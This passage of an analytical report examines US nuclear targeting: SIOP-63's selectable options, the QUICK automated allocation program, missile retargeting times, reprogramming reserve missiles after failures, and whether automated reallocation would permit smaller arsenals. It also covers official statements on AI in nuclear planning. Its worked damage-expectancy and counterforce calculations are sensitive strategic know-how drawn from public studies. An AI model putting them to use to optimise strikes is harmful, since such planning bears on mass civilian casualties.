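Even with months to work, the staff could not meet every fallout limit. For SIOP-62, they had estimated fallout as if only the largest weapon would explode at each aim point. The new guidance required them to add up the fallout from multiple weapons, and the totals exceeded the limits in some places. Planners chose smaller warheads, raised the burst heights and changed the delivery vehicles, but in May some totals were still too high. The Joint Chiefs approved the plan in June anyway and told the staff to keep trying. Anyone who changes a plan during a crisis must also account for the combined fallout, with far less time to do it.

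### What selectable options cost

SIOP-63 divided its targets into three tasks. Task I covered nuclear delivery forces such as bombers and missiles. Task II covered other military targets outside major cities, and Task III covered military targets inside cities, along with critical industry and government control centres. A president could choose from five combinations of these tasks.

| Option | When | Attack | Forces held back |
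|---|---|---|---|
| I | The United States strikes first to forestall an attack | Task I | Those for Tasks II and III |
| II | The United States strikes first to forestall an attack | Tasks I and II | Those for Task III |
| III | After warning of an enemy attack | Task I | Those for Tasks II and III |
| IV | After warning of an enemy attack | Tasks I and II | Those for Task III |
| V | After warning of an enemy attack | Tasks I, II and III | None |

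A president could also spare particular countries or use only the forces on alert. Strategic Air Command counted as many as 4,000 possible courses of action. SIOP-63 was in force during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

The options made more work for the planners, because the same bomber might need a different target under each one. When the needs of two options conflicted, planners had to favour Option V, the all-out attack after warning. They gave Option III the lowest priority, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs doubted that anyone would ever use it. Some of the smaller attacks therefore had to use assignments that suited the largest one.

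Choosing an option also required communications that might not survive. Vice Admiral Edward Parker, the planning staff's deputy director until January 1962, doubted that commanders could rely on them under nuclear attack.

### How QUICK automated the allocation

Ten years later, a computer could do most of this matching in a war game. *The NMCSSC Quick-Reacting General War Gaming System (QUICK)* (Hardiman, Sarassas and colleagues, 1972) describes a program that generated nuclear war plans for both sides and then simulated the war. The Joint Chiefs' gaming agency had requested it as a research tool. It did not produce the SIOP, but its steps show what automated allocation involved.

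1. The user selects one side's weapons and the other side's targets, and sets the targets' values.
2. The program groups weapons of the same type and readiness that are based near one another, so that it can treat them as identical at first.
3. It calculates flight times and the probability that each group's weapons will destroy each target.
4. It allocates weapons from the groups to the targets so as to destroy the greatest expected value.
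5. It chooses exact aim points for targets that consist of several parts.
6. It assigns the strikes to individual missiles and bombers, and adds routes, refuelling and timings.
7. It can then summarise the expected damage for the user.

In the first step, the user connects separate scales of target value by comparing one target from each, rather than comparing every target with every other. The manual gives an example with two cities and two missile sites. The database rates Moscow at 80 and Kiev at 60 on one scale, and the missile sites at 5 and 1 on another. The user then compares Moscow with the more valuable site, and gives Moscow 16 and the site 10. QUICK adjusts all four values so that they add up to 1,000, which makes Moscow worth 400, Kiev 300 and the missile sites 250 and 50. If the user had given the site 20 instead of 10, it would have been worth 385 and Moscow only 308, so a single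 judgement can shift the whole plan from cities towards missiles.

QUICK allocated weapons using generalised Lagrange multipliers, which in effect set a minimum amount of expected damage that each weapon must add. In the earlier Kestrel example, successive missiles add 6, 2.4 and 0.96 points of expected damage, so Kestrel gets two missiles if the minimum is 2 points and one if it is 3. If this assigns more missiles than are available across all targets, the program raises the minimum and tries again.

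The user could require a minimum level of damage for a target, set a maximum, reserve a type of weapon for certain targets, or fix a pairing of weapon and target in advance. QUICK could also account for weapons that fail together, which the basic formula ignores.

When QUICK allocated warheads from a group, it did not check whether the targets for one missile's warheads were close enough together. It therefore had to drop some assignments later, and it added imaginary warheads at the start to make up for the loss. For missiles with several warheads, the standard addition was 10 per cent plus two missile loads. A group of 50 missiles with three warheads each has 150 real warheads, so QUICK would add another 21. It lowered the group's assumed chance of surviving until launch to offset the addition, and removed the surplus when it assigned the individual missiles.

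QUICK could run without stopping, but users generally halted it after each stage to inspect the output. If they disliked a plan, they could change the objectives and run the program again. Hardiman and colleagues note that the part of QUICK that generates plans does not check whether the targets are appropriate.

### Loading a new target into a missile

A new assignment has no effect until the missile's computer contains the data for the new target. For the first Minuteman missiles, which entered service in 1962, Strategic Air Command prepared the data on tape in Omaha. A team then took the tape to the silo and replaced the old one. The process took 16 to 24 hours for one missile and 45 days for the whole force, according to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, a web history of the Air Force's launch consoles.

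Engineers reduced the delay by storing several targets in each missile. *The U.S. ICBM Force* (Builder, Kephart and Laupa, 1975) lists one target for the original Minuteman, two for the 1963 version, and eight for the Minuteman 2 of 1965, which could also hold 100 war plan options. The Minuteman 3 of 1970 had three warheads and could store three sets of three targets. Nuclear Companion gives different figures: six targets for the Minuteman 2 and four sets for the Minuteman 3. Selecting a stored target takes seconds, but planners must have chosen it beforehand.

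The Command Data Buffer, which the Air Force introduced in the 1970s, could load targets that were not already stored. Headquarters sent the coordinates to the missile base or the launch crew, and a computer calculated the trajectory and transmitted it to the missile. This took 25 minutes per missile, and each squadron of 50 missiles could load only one at a time. At that rate a squadron needed almost 21 hours, and so did the whole force, because the squadrons could work in parallel. The Air Force's estimate was close to this, at 20.5 hours. Changing the targets of ten missiles would take 25 minutes if each was in a different squadron, but more than four hours if they were all in the same one.

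In the 1990s, the Air Force installed new consoles, called Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT), in 50 launch control centres, partly because a growing number of Soviet targets could move. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, tasks that took 30 or 40 minutes with the older Command Data Buffer took a few minutes with REACT. Nuclear Companion gives 25 minutes for the older system, perhaps because the two sources count different steps.

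| Method | One missile | Whole Minuteman force |
|---|---|---|
| Tape carried to the silo, 1960s | 16 to 24 hours | 45 days |
| Command Data Buffer, 1970s | 25 to 40 minutes | 20.5 hours |
| REACT, 1990s | A few minutes | 4 to 8 hours, if each missile takes 5 to 10 minutes |
| Selecting a stored target | Seconds | Not applicable |

The whole-force time for REACT in the table is a calculation, which assumes that squadrons still load one missile at a time.

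REACT handles targeting orders and launch orders as separate types of message, so a crew can retarget a missile without an order to fire it. Crews also retarget missiles in peacetime. One Minuteman base had to retarget up to 22 missiles a month as part of maintaining their guidance systems.

The Navy began planning a similar system for its Trident missile submarines in 1985 and started to install it in October 2003. A submarine at sea must receive a new target before the crew can load it into a missile, which adds to the delay. Headquarters may not learn whether the crew has made the change.

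Public information about other countries mostly covers where their missiles are aimed, with little about how fast crews can change the targets. In 1994, the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other in day-to-day operations. Britain and Russia made a similar agreement that year, as did the United States and China in 1998. Such promises are easy to reverse if a missile can switch to a stored target in seconds. Britain has said that its submarines normally need several days' notice to fire, but this describes their state of alert, not how long retargeting takes.

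### Why choosing a target takes longer than loading it

The loading times exclude the time needed to decide which missile should strike which target. Discussing this earlier stage at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, said he would rather be able to offer a president options in a couple of minutes than ask for a couple of hours (transcript, *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3*, CSIS, 2024). These were informal remarks, not measurements, but they suggest that choosing and checking take longer than loading.

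Suppose the staff need two hours to choose and check a missile for Kestrel, and 25 minutes to load the target. Reducing the loading time to five minutes would shorten the whole process by only 14 per cent, from 145 minutes to 125. Reducing the time for choosing and checking to two minutes would shorten it by 81 per cent, to 27 minutes.

Faster software alone cannot achieve that reduction. A desktop computer can already match thousands of weapons to targets in minutes, and finding one missile for one new target is a much smaller problem. Most of the two hours would probably go to other work. Analysts have to confirm that Kestrel is a command post, planners have to estimate the damage and fallout, a lawyer has to weigh the harm to civilians, and a senior officer has to approve the result. If the matching took ten of the 120 minutes, making it instant would still leave 110 minutes of other work.

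Strategic Command's staff could do many of these checks before the president asks. They could examine possible targets and several suitable weapons for each, then combine them into a plan during a crisis. Adaptive planning would then be fast because staff had done much of it beforehand, as with selectable options. If nobody had examined a target, staff could answer within minutes only if AI also did much of the checking or people checked less.

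### What officials have said about AI in planning

Cotton told the Washington audience that AI could help the command's planning staff, for example by processing intelligence and keeping track of the state of the forces. Both tasks provide inputs to an attack plan. Knowing sooner that Missile 7 is out of order would help a planner even if a person still chose its replacement. Cotton ruled out a machine like the one in *WarGames*.

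In a posture statement to the US Senate in March 2025, Cotton wrote that Strategic Command would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". A person would stay "in the loop" for any action critical to the President's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons, or to carrying out that decision. The section on AI mentions cybersecurity and situational awareness, but not matching weapons to targets.

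Other officers have described different uses for AI. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), a defence news report on a panel of Air Force and Space Force officers, quotes a general who wanted AI to find the fastest and safest route for a message from the President to the forces. A colonel suggested using it to predict when equipment would need maintenance. A third officer stressed that the President would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon.

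In June 2026, DefenseScoop published *Combatant commands generating war plans 'faster and sooner' with AI*, a joint interview with Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, and General Randall Reed, the head of Transportation Command, which moves troops and equipment. Neither officer described AI choosing targets for nuclear weapons. Reed used the phrase "faster and sooner" to describe options that Transportation Command prepares for Correll to consider. Correll said that AI was helping Strategic Command to "accelerate decision loops", but that the command would be "very deliberate" about technology for its nuclear forces and would keep a human in the loop for decisions.

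### How much is known about adaptive targeting

The most detailed public account of AI in nuclear targeting comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US research organisation. In it, Saltini and colleagues use the term "adaptive targeting" for changing targets and their priorities as new intelligence arrives or conditions change. They contrast older planning, which fixed flight profiles and support in advance, with a model in which AI tools keep producing and comparing new strike options.

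Their account, which is partly inferred, combines existing systems, official aims and their own expectations.

| Function | What is on record | What Saltini and colleagues infer or expect |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the target database current | Agencies combine satellite, drone and sensor data with older records | A planned network of undersea sensors could help to find targets and redirect submarines |
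| Ranking the targets | The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review lists adaptive nuclear planning as a function of NC3 | AI could recommend new priorities and a different weapon for a target |
| Sending changes to the forces | A Navy network connects communications, sensors and combat systems on board ships and submarines | A new Navy data link will probably use AI, although its manufacturer does not mention it |
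| Assessing a strike | Satellites and aircraft can photograph the results | AI could assess the damage faster and update the target list |

Saltini and colleagues usually mark their inferences with words such as "can" or "in principle", but not always. For instance, they state as fact that the system automatically adjusts its list of target priorities when it detects changes. They cite no source and name no system that does this, so the claim is better read as a description of how adaptive targeting might work. They also write that AI already updates targets in Ukraine and Israel, but those wars are conventional.

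They consider it highly likely that advanced AI is already being integrated into NC3, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic work with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. In their own description, however, OpenAI's project lets laboratory researchers test its models on research tasks, and Anthropic's evaluates what its model can do in the nuclear field and what risks it poses. The laboratories design and maintain warheads, while Strategic Command plans their use, so these projects are weak evidence that AI is helping to assign nuclear weapons to targets.

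## Reassigning a target when a missile fails

Nuclear planners can prepare for missile failures by holding some missiles in reserve. If Missile 7 fails to launch, a reserve missile, say Missile 21, can take over its target, the buried command post Kestrel. The strategic literature calls this reprogramming. It is a narrow form of reallocation because it replaces the weapon without changing the list of targets.

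The idea is decades old. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017), a study of how technology has made nuclear arsenals easier to destroy, cites a 1976 warning from John Steinbruner and Thomas Garwin. They thought others were exaggerating the threat to American missile silos, but said the silos would become highly vulnerable if Soviet missiles became very accurate and Soviet planners used reprogramming.

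### The six steps of reprogramming

Replacing Missile 7 takes six steps, and software could do most of the work in the first four.

| Step | What it needs | What software could do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the failure | A report from the silo, or a sensor that watches the launch | Register equipment faults and missing reports |
| Identify the uncovered target | The attack plan and a record of which missiles have left | All of it |
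| Choose a reserve missile | Range, timing, damage expectancy and fallout for each candidate | The whole calculation, once people have set the values and limits |
| Load the target | A working link to the missile's computer | All of it |
| Approve the change | A person with authority, or a rule that such a person approved earlier | Check that the change obeys the rule |
| Launch the reserve missile | A valid order that covers it, and a crew | Prepare and send the message |

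A launch crew will usually notice at once that its missile has not left. Headquarters, which chooses the replacement, may hear nothing, either because the missile failed or because it launched and the report was lost. Suppose one missile in ten fails and one in five reports of a successful launch is lost. Out of 100 missiles, headquarters would hear nothing about 28, of which only 10 had failed. A program that replaced all 28 would send 18 reserve missiles to targets that already had a warhead on the way.

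When Missile 7 fails, the program looks up its target, Kestrel, in the plan. It must also check whether another warhead is assigned to Kestrel, because if one is, a target with no weapon left may need the reserve missile more.

Missile 21 must be able to reach Kestrel and do enough damage there without exceeding the fallout limits. Using a reserve missile leaves Missile 15 free to strike the coastal radar station, though planners have to keep the reserve out of the initial launch.

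Planners also need to plan the replacement's arrival time before the attack. They space warheads to avoid fratricide, and a late replacement could fly into dust from a nearby strike. Lieber and Press note that a plan making full use of reprogramming would need at least two arrival windows, one for the original missiles and one for the replacements. Some reserve missiles might have to fly on higher paths to clear the dust.

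Loading a target takes seconds if the missile already stores it, and minutes if it does not. Russia may be at least as fast as the United States. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, told Congress in 1997 that Russia could reprogram its silo-based missiles in 10 seconds.

Approval could take much longer than loading if a senior officer has to consider each change, or almost no time if a leader has already approved a rule for replacements. The launch order must also cover Missile 21, since a crew cannot fire it under an order that names only the original twenty missiles.

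### Which failures show in time

A missile can fail anywhere between its silo and its target. A replacement is useful only if someone learns of the failure early enough.

| Failure | When it usually shows | Whether a reserve missile can take over |
|---|---|---|
| The missile does not launch | At once, to the crew | Yes |
| The missile fails in boost, while its engines are burning | Within minutes, to satellites that detect the engines' heat | Yes, if someone can tell which missile it was |
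| The guidance or warhead fails after boost | At the target, if at all | Only in a later round |
| Enemy defences intercept the warhead | Often late in the flight | Only in a later round, and against the same defences |

A missile becomes much harder to watch once boost ends. During boost, the engine gives off intense heat, flames and smoke, according to INSS's *How Does a Ballistic Missile Work*, a guide from an Israeli research institute. When the fuel runs out, the engine separates and the rest of the missile coasts through space. From a distance, a warhead with a faulty fuse looks the same as a working one until it fails to explode.

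A satellite may detect a missile's failure, even during boost, without identifying which missile failed. If ten missiles leave neighbouring silos within a minute and one engine cuts out, somebody has to match the failure to a silo before a program can look up that missile's target.

Discovering a failure late also delays the strike, because the replacement has to fly the whole route. Suppose the flight to Kestrel takes 30 minutes and reprogramming takes five. If Missile 7 fails visibly two minutes after launch, Missile 21's warhead arrives seven minutes after the original was due. If nobody detects the failure until nothing explodes at Kestrel, the replacement arrives 35 minutes late. A bunker will still be there, though its staff may have left. A missile silo may be empty by then, and a truck-mounted launcher may be many kilometres away.

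A warhead already on its way to the radar station cannot be redirected to Kestrel. After boost, its speed and direction determine where it will land, and it has no engine to change its course. A missile with several warheads has a carrier that puts each on a slightly different path, but the carrier follows instructions the crew loaded before launch. Some American warheads have what Lieber and Press call a compensating fuse, which raises or lowers the burst to make up for an error in the warhead's path. This improves the chance of hitting the original target but does not allow the warhead to be sent to a new one.

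Reprogramming therefore compensates for only some of the losses counted in the damage expectancy formula. Weapon system reliability covers failures at launch, during boost and afterwards, but planners can readily replace only missiles whose failure is detected by the end of boost. Interception is counted in a different factor, the probability of penetrating defences.

### Launching in several rounds

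The static assignment problem does not allow reprogramming, because the planner commits every weapon at once. *The dynamic weapon-target assignment problem* (1989), by Hosein and Athans, two engineers then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a version with several rounds. The paper is about missile defence, so its "targets" are incoming missiles. The defender fires some interceptors, observes the results and then assigns more.

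In the static problem, a planner only has to pair weapons with targets. When weapons are fired over several rounds, the planner must also decide how many to hold back and set a rule for using them based on the results of earlier rounds.

Suppose a planner has three missiles and two targets worth 10 each. In the static problem, the best plan sends two missiles to one target and one to the other. With two rounds, the planner can send one missile to each target and wait before assigning the third. The benefit of waiting depends on what the planner can see between rounds.

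The table compares two types of missile, one more accurate than the other. One in ten of each type fails visibly, at launch or in boost. Of the rest, the less accurate missiles destroy their targets two times in three, which gives a damage expectancy of 0.6, and the more accurate ones always do, which gives 0.9.

| What the planner sees before assigning the third missile | Expected value destroyed, less accurate type | Expected value destroyed, accurate type |
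|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the static problem) | 14.40 | 18.90 |
| Failures at launch and in boost | 14.76 | 19.71 |
| The damage at both targets | 15.84 | 19.71 |

With the less accurate type, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one of the first two missiles fails visibly. The third then goes to an uncovered target and adds 6 points. Otherwise it backs up a missile already on its way and adds only 2. Seeing the launch failures gives the planner only a quarter of the improvement that seeing the damage would, because most failures happen later. With the accurate type, it gives all of that improvement, so better accuracy makes reprogramming more valuable.

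Planning several rounds also makes the calculation larger. If each of 20 missiles can fail visibly or not, the first round has more than a million possible outcomes, and the planner would need a good second-round assignment for each. One approach is to wait for the actual outcome and solve the problem again, which modern software can do in seconds. However, this does not determine how many missiles to hold back from the first round.

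To set that number, a program has to estimate how much a reserve missile will be worth later. Ahner and Parson do this in *Optimal Multi-stage Allocation of Weapons to Targets* for two rounds, where the planner knows the first round's targets but has only probabilities for the second round's. Their program simulates many possible second rounds to improve its estimate of the value of the weapons it keeps. They prove that this method finds the best strategy for the two-round problem. The same reasoning would apply to a nuclear reserve meant to cover both failed missiles and newly discovered targets.

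The best use of a reserve also depends on whether targets matter separately or as a group. *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I* (Hosein and Athans, 1990) assigns values to the places under attack instead of to the incoming missiles. A city attacked by five missiles probably survives only if the defender stops all five. The best plan may leave some places undefended so that others have enough interceptors.

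An attacker can face the same kind of problem. Suppose the enemy can command its forces from either Kestrel or a second bunker, and the missiles assigned to both fail. If only one reserve missile remains, sending it to Kestrel achieves little because the enemy can still command from the other bunker, but a program that scored each bunker separately would send it anyway.

Waiting for a second round is riskier if the enemy can destroy the command posts that direct it. Hosein, Athans and J. T. Walton studied this case in 1988 for a defender with vulnerable command and control centres. The three-missile example can include this risk by assuming that the third missile never launches if its headquarters is lost. If the planner can see only launch and boost failures, holding back a less accurate missile is then worthwhile only if the chance of losing the headquarters is below 13 per cent. For the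 accurate type, the limit is 47 per cent.

Planners could reduce this drawback by giving the reserve missile a default target, which its crew would attack if no message came by a certain time. But if the radio link failed, the crew could attack that target even though headquarters had meant to redirect the missile or cancel the launch.

### Jackson's study of retargeting under attack

Victor Jackson was also mainly concerned with the danger to headquarters in *Dynamic Retargeting for U.S. Strategic Forces* (1982), a RAND Corporation study for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency. He asked whether American forces could change targets quickly enough in a crisis or war. The number of possible attack options was growing, while each land-based missile could store only a few targets.

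Jackson reviewed the procedures for each type of weapon, talked to Air Force and Navy personnel and visited a missile base. He then considered six situations, ranging from normal peacetime to the period after a large nuclear exchange. For each one, he traced the steps from receiving the first information, through the leaders' decision and the preparation of orders, to having a weapon ready for launch. He analyzed the procedures without running timed trials.

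Jackson found no serious difficulty in four of the situations (peacetime, a crisis, a regional war and a limited Soviet nuclear attack), because either there would be enough time or the organisations that did the work would still be mostly intact. In the other two, the execution of the main war plan and the fighting that might follow it, retargeting would often be urgent, and Soviet attacks could already have killed some of the people and destroyed some of the computers it depended on.

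According to Jackson, planners replacing a failed weapon in the main plan would need to know only that the original attack had not taken place and that another weapon was available, because they would already have the data on the target. Jackson presumed that the President and the Secretary of Defense would never learn the details of such a change.

The amount of new planning depended on where the replacement came from. A submarine crew needed almost no new orders to replace a failed missile with another on board. If a bomber took over targets from several sorties in a different unit, staff would have to prepare and distribute a whole new order.

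Missiles with several warheads also complicated reassignment. If one failed before releasing any warheads, a suitable replacement might be able to take over all its targets. But if single targets survived in different places, planners would have to sort them into new groups that one missile could cover, or use single-warhead missiles. The Minuteman II had a single warhead, but nobody could load a new target into it from outside the silo, so after an attack its crew could probably choose only from the eight already stored.

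The weakest point was the planning staff in Omaha, which alone matched weapons to targets in peacetime. A duplicate staff elsewhere would probably come under attack at the same time. Jackson favoured adding backups where possible and making sure that the President's immediate military staff and the launch units could together do the work if necessary. Submarine crews could already group targets for their own missiles, but Minuteman crews could do so only by trial and error, a problem Jackson thought would be easy to fix.

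The released version has large deletions, including most of the recommendations. The remaining text ranks more efficient retargeting as only a third priority. The glossary contains the term "automatic target reassignment", but the released text doesn't explain it. Jackson also uses "reprogramming" differently, to mean switching a missile to a target it already stores.

A modern program could find a replacement far faster than the Omaha staff could in 1982. It would still need both facts that Jackson identified, and a nuclear attack could cut the links that carry them.

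### Lieber and Press's estimates

Lieber and Press calculated what reprogramming could add to a counterforce attack, which targets an opponent's nuclear forces. They considered two hypothetical sets of targets. The first, 100 moderately hard shelters for mobile missiles, represents a disarming attack on North Korea or a limited strike on China. The second, 200 hardened silos, represents Russia's fixed long-range missiles.

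The argument starts from accuracy. A warhead can hit its target, miss it, or break down. In the past, misses were common, and an explosion near the target raised dust that could destroy later warheads, so a third or fourth warhead added little. Accurate warheads seldom miss, so targets survive mainly because of mechanical failure.

| Attack | Warheads per target | Shelters left out of 100 | Silos left out of 200 |
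|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III in 1985 | 2 | 8 | 42 |
| Minuteman III with better guidance | 2 | At least 4 | At least 8 |
| Trident II submarine missile with the high-yield W88 warhead | 2 | At least 4 | At least 8 |
| Trident II with W88, at 90 per cent reliability | 2 | At least 1 | At least 2 |
| The same, with reprogramming | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, without reprogramming | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Trident II with the lower-yield W76 warhead and a compensating fuse | 2 | 0 | 1 |

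The "at least" figures are minimums that follow from the missiles' reliability, not results from Lieber and Press. From the fourth row on, Lieber and Press put reliability at 90 per cent instead of the traditional 80. At 80 per cent, both missiles assigned to a target fail 4 per cent of the time, so four shelters and eight silos would survive even if accuracy were perfect. Lieber and Press judge that the attacks in the second and third rows improve on 1985 but would not effectively disarm an opponent with many targets.

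Reprogramming destroys most of the targets that would otherwise survive. In the fifth row, reserve missiles replace those that fail in boost, and no targets are expected to survive. Assigning a third warhead to every target has the same result without reprogramming. The last row probably includes reprogramming too, since failures alone would otherwise leave two silos instead of one.

The zeros must be rounded, because no missile in the model works every time. International Security's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a policy brief on the same research, gives one submarine-launched warhead about a 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo, up from 9 per cent in 1985. With three such warheads per silo, an average of 0.2 silos out of 200 would survive, which rounds to zero but still means an 18 per cent chance that at least one survives.

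The estimate that no silos survive with reprogramming also depends on how many failures are detected in time. Suppose every warhead that arrives destroys its silo, and each detected failure gets one replacement. At 90 per cent reliability, the expected number of surviving silos then falls below one half only if at least 56 per cent of failures are detected by the end of boost. If only 30 per cent are, about one silo survives. A single surviving silo could matter a great deal, because its missile might carry several warheads.

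Lieber and Press describe the table as simply the output of a model, and consider it better evidence of a trend than of how vulnerable a particular arsenal is. The model leaves out the skill of the attacking forces, errors in target intelligence, and the chance that the other side launches its missiles on warning. They think it understates the danger to hard targets because it also leaves out conventional weapons. By contrast, Glaser (2025), introducing a later set of articles in *The end of MAD?*, finds that they suggest "poor and declining" prospects for the United States to limit the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war.

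Omitting launch on warning is a particular problem for reprogramming. Replacement warheads arrive after the first explosions, which would remove any doubt an opponent had about the warning. The opponent may therefore launch missiles before the replacements arrive, but a silo hit after its missile has left still counts as destroyed in the table.

Lieber and Press do not know whether American war plans make full use of reprogramming. They think the United States and the other major nuclear powers could technically do it, and that existing plans may already include it.

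## Whether automation would allow smaller arsenals

Planners who want to be sure of destroying a target such as Kestrel can assign two missiles to it from the start. If they can replace a missile that fails, one missile and a share in a common reserve may be enough. They might then need only a few reserve missiles instead of a second missile for every target. This reasoning leads easily to the claim that automated reallocation would let a country keep fewer nuclear weapons.

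### The argument and who has made it

The claim rests on four premises:

1. The number of weapons a country needs depends on how many targets it wants to threaten and how much damage it requires.
2. Some of those weapons are spares, which the country keeps only in case others fail.
3. Reallocation during an attack would make some of the spares unnecessary.
4. A government would remove weapons that it no longer needed.

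People more often imply than state that automation would allow smaller arsenals. Austin Long, for example, expects software to make attacks more efficient, which would imply that fewer weapons could do the same damage. The closest official argument concerns flexible forces in general rather than automation. *The Matrix of Deterrence* (Kristensen 2001) reviews six partly declassified studies of force size by Strategic Command and its predecessor. In one of them, the 1993 Sun City study, planners judged deeper cuts "unjustifiable" unless the remaining forces became much more flexible and could still threaten the full range of targets. They treated flexibility as a condition for accepting cuts rather than a reason to make them.

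Officials have made a similar argument about better warheads. According to the Center for Public Integrity, current and former US officials said new fuses and other improvements had made warheads more effective against hardened targets, so in some cases fewer weapons could meet the aims of the war plan. That might allow a smaller arsenal.

The people who studied retargeting itself had other aims. Jackson was concerned with the growing number of attack options. Walker, an Air Force colonel, urged faster retargeting so that forces could carry out the strategy leaders had chosen.

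### A calculation with 100 targets

Suppose a planner has 100 equally valuable targets and missiles with one warhead each. Nine missiles in ten work, and a warhead that arrives destroys its target 95 per cent of the time. Assigning one missile to each target would destroy an expected 85.5 per cent of them (0.9 × 0.95). Assigning two would raise that to 97.9 per cent but require 200 missiles.

Now suppose that headquarters sees every failure in time and keeps sending replacements until one works. Every target then receives one working warhead, and the expected damage is 95 per cent. This takes an average of 100 ÷ 0.9, or about 111, launches. But a planner with only 111 missiles would run out more than 40 per cent of the time. To be at least 95 per cent confident of having 100 that work, the planner needs 117. If each missile carried three warheads, each failure would lose all three, and the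 planner would need 41 missiles with 123 warheads, even if any missile could cover any three targets.

How much this saves depends on the damage that the planner must achieve.

| Required damage | Missiles without replacement | Missiles with replacement | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent on every target | 200 | 117 | 83 |
| 97 per cent on every target | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 90 per cent on average | 137 | 106 | 31 |
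| 97 per cent on average | 193 | 158 | 35 |

In the first row, a single missile falls just short of 90 per cent. Without replacement, the planner has to add a second missile for every target, which takes each target well above the requirement. Replacement gets each target to 95 per cent and saves 83 missiles. It saves nothing if the requirement is 97 per cent, because one working warhead is not enough. Every target then needs a second missile, and two missiles reach 97.9 per cent without replacement. Replacement also saves nothing at 85 per cent, because one missile per target is sufficient.

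Much of the large saving therefore comes from rounding up. If the planner has to average 90 per cent across the targets, only 37 of them need a second missile, and replacement saves 31 missiles instead of 83. The favourable case is still realistic. The guidance for SIOP-63 called for 90 per cent on the most important military targets, and in Lieber and Press's model, two warheads per silo with reprogramming did as well as three without it.

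### How many weapons are spares against breakdown

American planners have assigned an average of well over one warhead to each aim point. The Phoenix study, which Strategic Air Command completed in September 1991, gave a rule of thumb of 20 warheads for every eight targets. It normally relied on only one warhead reaching each aim point, since "if any weapon arrives, it will accomplish the task required". Kristensen applied the ratio to the 6,000 warheads allowed under the START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union and got 2,400 aim points.

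Most of the extra warheads in a ratio of 2.5 per aim point were probably there for reasons other than breakdowns, which limits the possible savings. The rule also allowed for enemy attacks before launch, local defences and bad weather, and planners held some warheads in reserve. If the rule meant that eight of 20 warheads would arrive on average, the chance of arrival was 0.4. With a weapon system reliability of 0.9, the other hazards must have reduced that chance much more than breakdowns did. Replacing every missile that broke down would then cut the 20 warheads to 18, a saving of 10 per cent.

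The saving would be larger with less reliable missiles. In 1975, Builder and colleagues gave reliabilities of 0.80 for the Titan 2, 0.87 for the Minuteman 2 and 0.85 for the Minuteman 3. At 0.80, replacement would cut the 20 warheads to 16. The saving would also be larger if planners had rounded up to whole weapons at each aim point, as in the 90 per cent example. The details of the rule are still secret, so nobody outside the government can say how much of the 2.5 came from rounding.

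### What a shared reserve does not cover

The 117-missile plan works only if headquarters sees enough of the failures in time. If it sees a share *s* of them in time, the expected damage is 0.855 ÷ (1 − 0.1*s*). With half of the failures visible, the expected damage is exactly 90 per cent. With fewer, the plan misses a 90 per cent requirement and the planner must return to two missiles per target. Guidance and warhead faults usually show up too late to count towards *s*.

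Spare missiles also protect against a wrong estimate of reliability. If the true figure were 0.80 instead of 0.90, the 117 missiles would achieve about 89 per cent damage, while 200 missiles sent in pairs would still achieve 94 per cent. A planner who knew the true figure in advance would want about 135 missiles, but planners might learn it only during the attack.

A design fault could disable every warhead of one type, including those in reserve. Governments guard against this by keeping several types, so that one can replace another. Reallocation software would make switching easier, but the arsenal would still have to include the other types.

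Enemy defences are another reason for sending two warheads to each target. If defences stop one warhead in ten, and usually do so too late for a replacement to help, the expected damage from the 117-missile plan falls from 95 to 85.5 per cent. A planner who has to reach 90 per cent must then send a second missile to each target, so the plan no longer saves any missiles.

Reallocation does better against losses before launch, because a destroyed silo is easier to notice than a faulty fuse. Suppose an enemy attack destroys 30 per cent of the missiles at random. A fixed plan for 100 targets would need three missiles per target, or 300, to reach 90 per cent. A headquarters that knew which missiles had survived could manage with 168, since about 117 would be left. But nobody knows in advance how bad the attack will be. If it destroyed 60 per cent, a force of 300 would still have 120 missiles,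 but a force of 168 would have only 67, too few for the 100 targets.

The reserve also has to survive. A Carnegie Endowment study (2022) of the US land-based missile force projected that missiles in silos would become more vulnerable to precise conventional weapons in the medium term. A reserve in silos might therefore shrink before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Submarines are safer but harder to contact. The Phoenix study set aside a quarter of the missile submarines as a strategic reserve for contingencies and a limited second strike. If headquarters used those missiles to replace failures in the first strike, it would have fewer left for those purposes.

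Finally, headquarters must be able to receive reports and send orders after an attack. Jackson expected that some information about American forces would get through after a large attack, though perhaps with long delays, and that reports of missiles leaving their silos could help staff find missed targets. He thought it highly doubtful that the few critical parts of the satellite and sensor systems would survive. A country that removed its spare missiles would depend on these links to make up for failures, so an enemy would gain more by cutting them.

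### What governments do with more effective weapons

Even if planners needed fewer weapons to cover the same targets, their government could use the spare weapons to cover more targets or to meet a higher damage requirement. With the invented figures, 200 missiles cover 100 targets in pairs. If headquarters could see and replace every failure, the same 200 could cover 173 targets at 95 per cent damage each. A government could also keep the 100 targets and raise its damage requirement from 90 to 97 per cent, which would take all 200 missiles.

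The improved fuse shows both possibilities. The officials who spoke to the Center for Public Integrity thought it could allow fewer weapons. Responsible Statecraft describes a different use. The Trident submarines carry about 400 of the high-yield W88 warheads, too few to attack all the Russian and Chinese silos before the missiles in them can be launched. With the new fuse, the more numerous W76 warheads can attack those silos too. The submarines carry about 890 W76s, and the United States has 1,600 in total, so it could load more if no treaty prevented it. On this account, the better fuse allowed the force to cover both countries' silos and freed the W88s for other uses.

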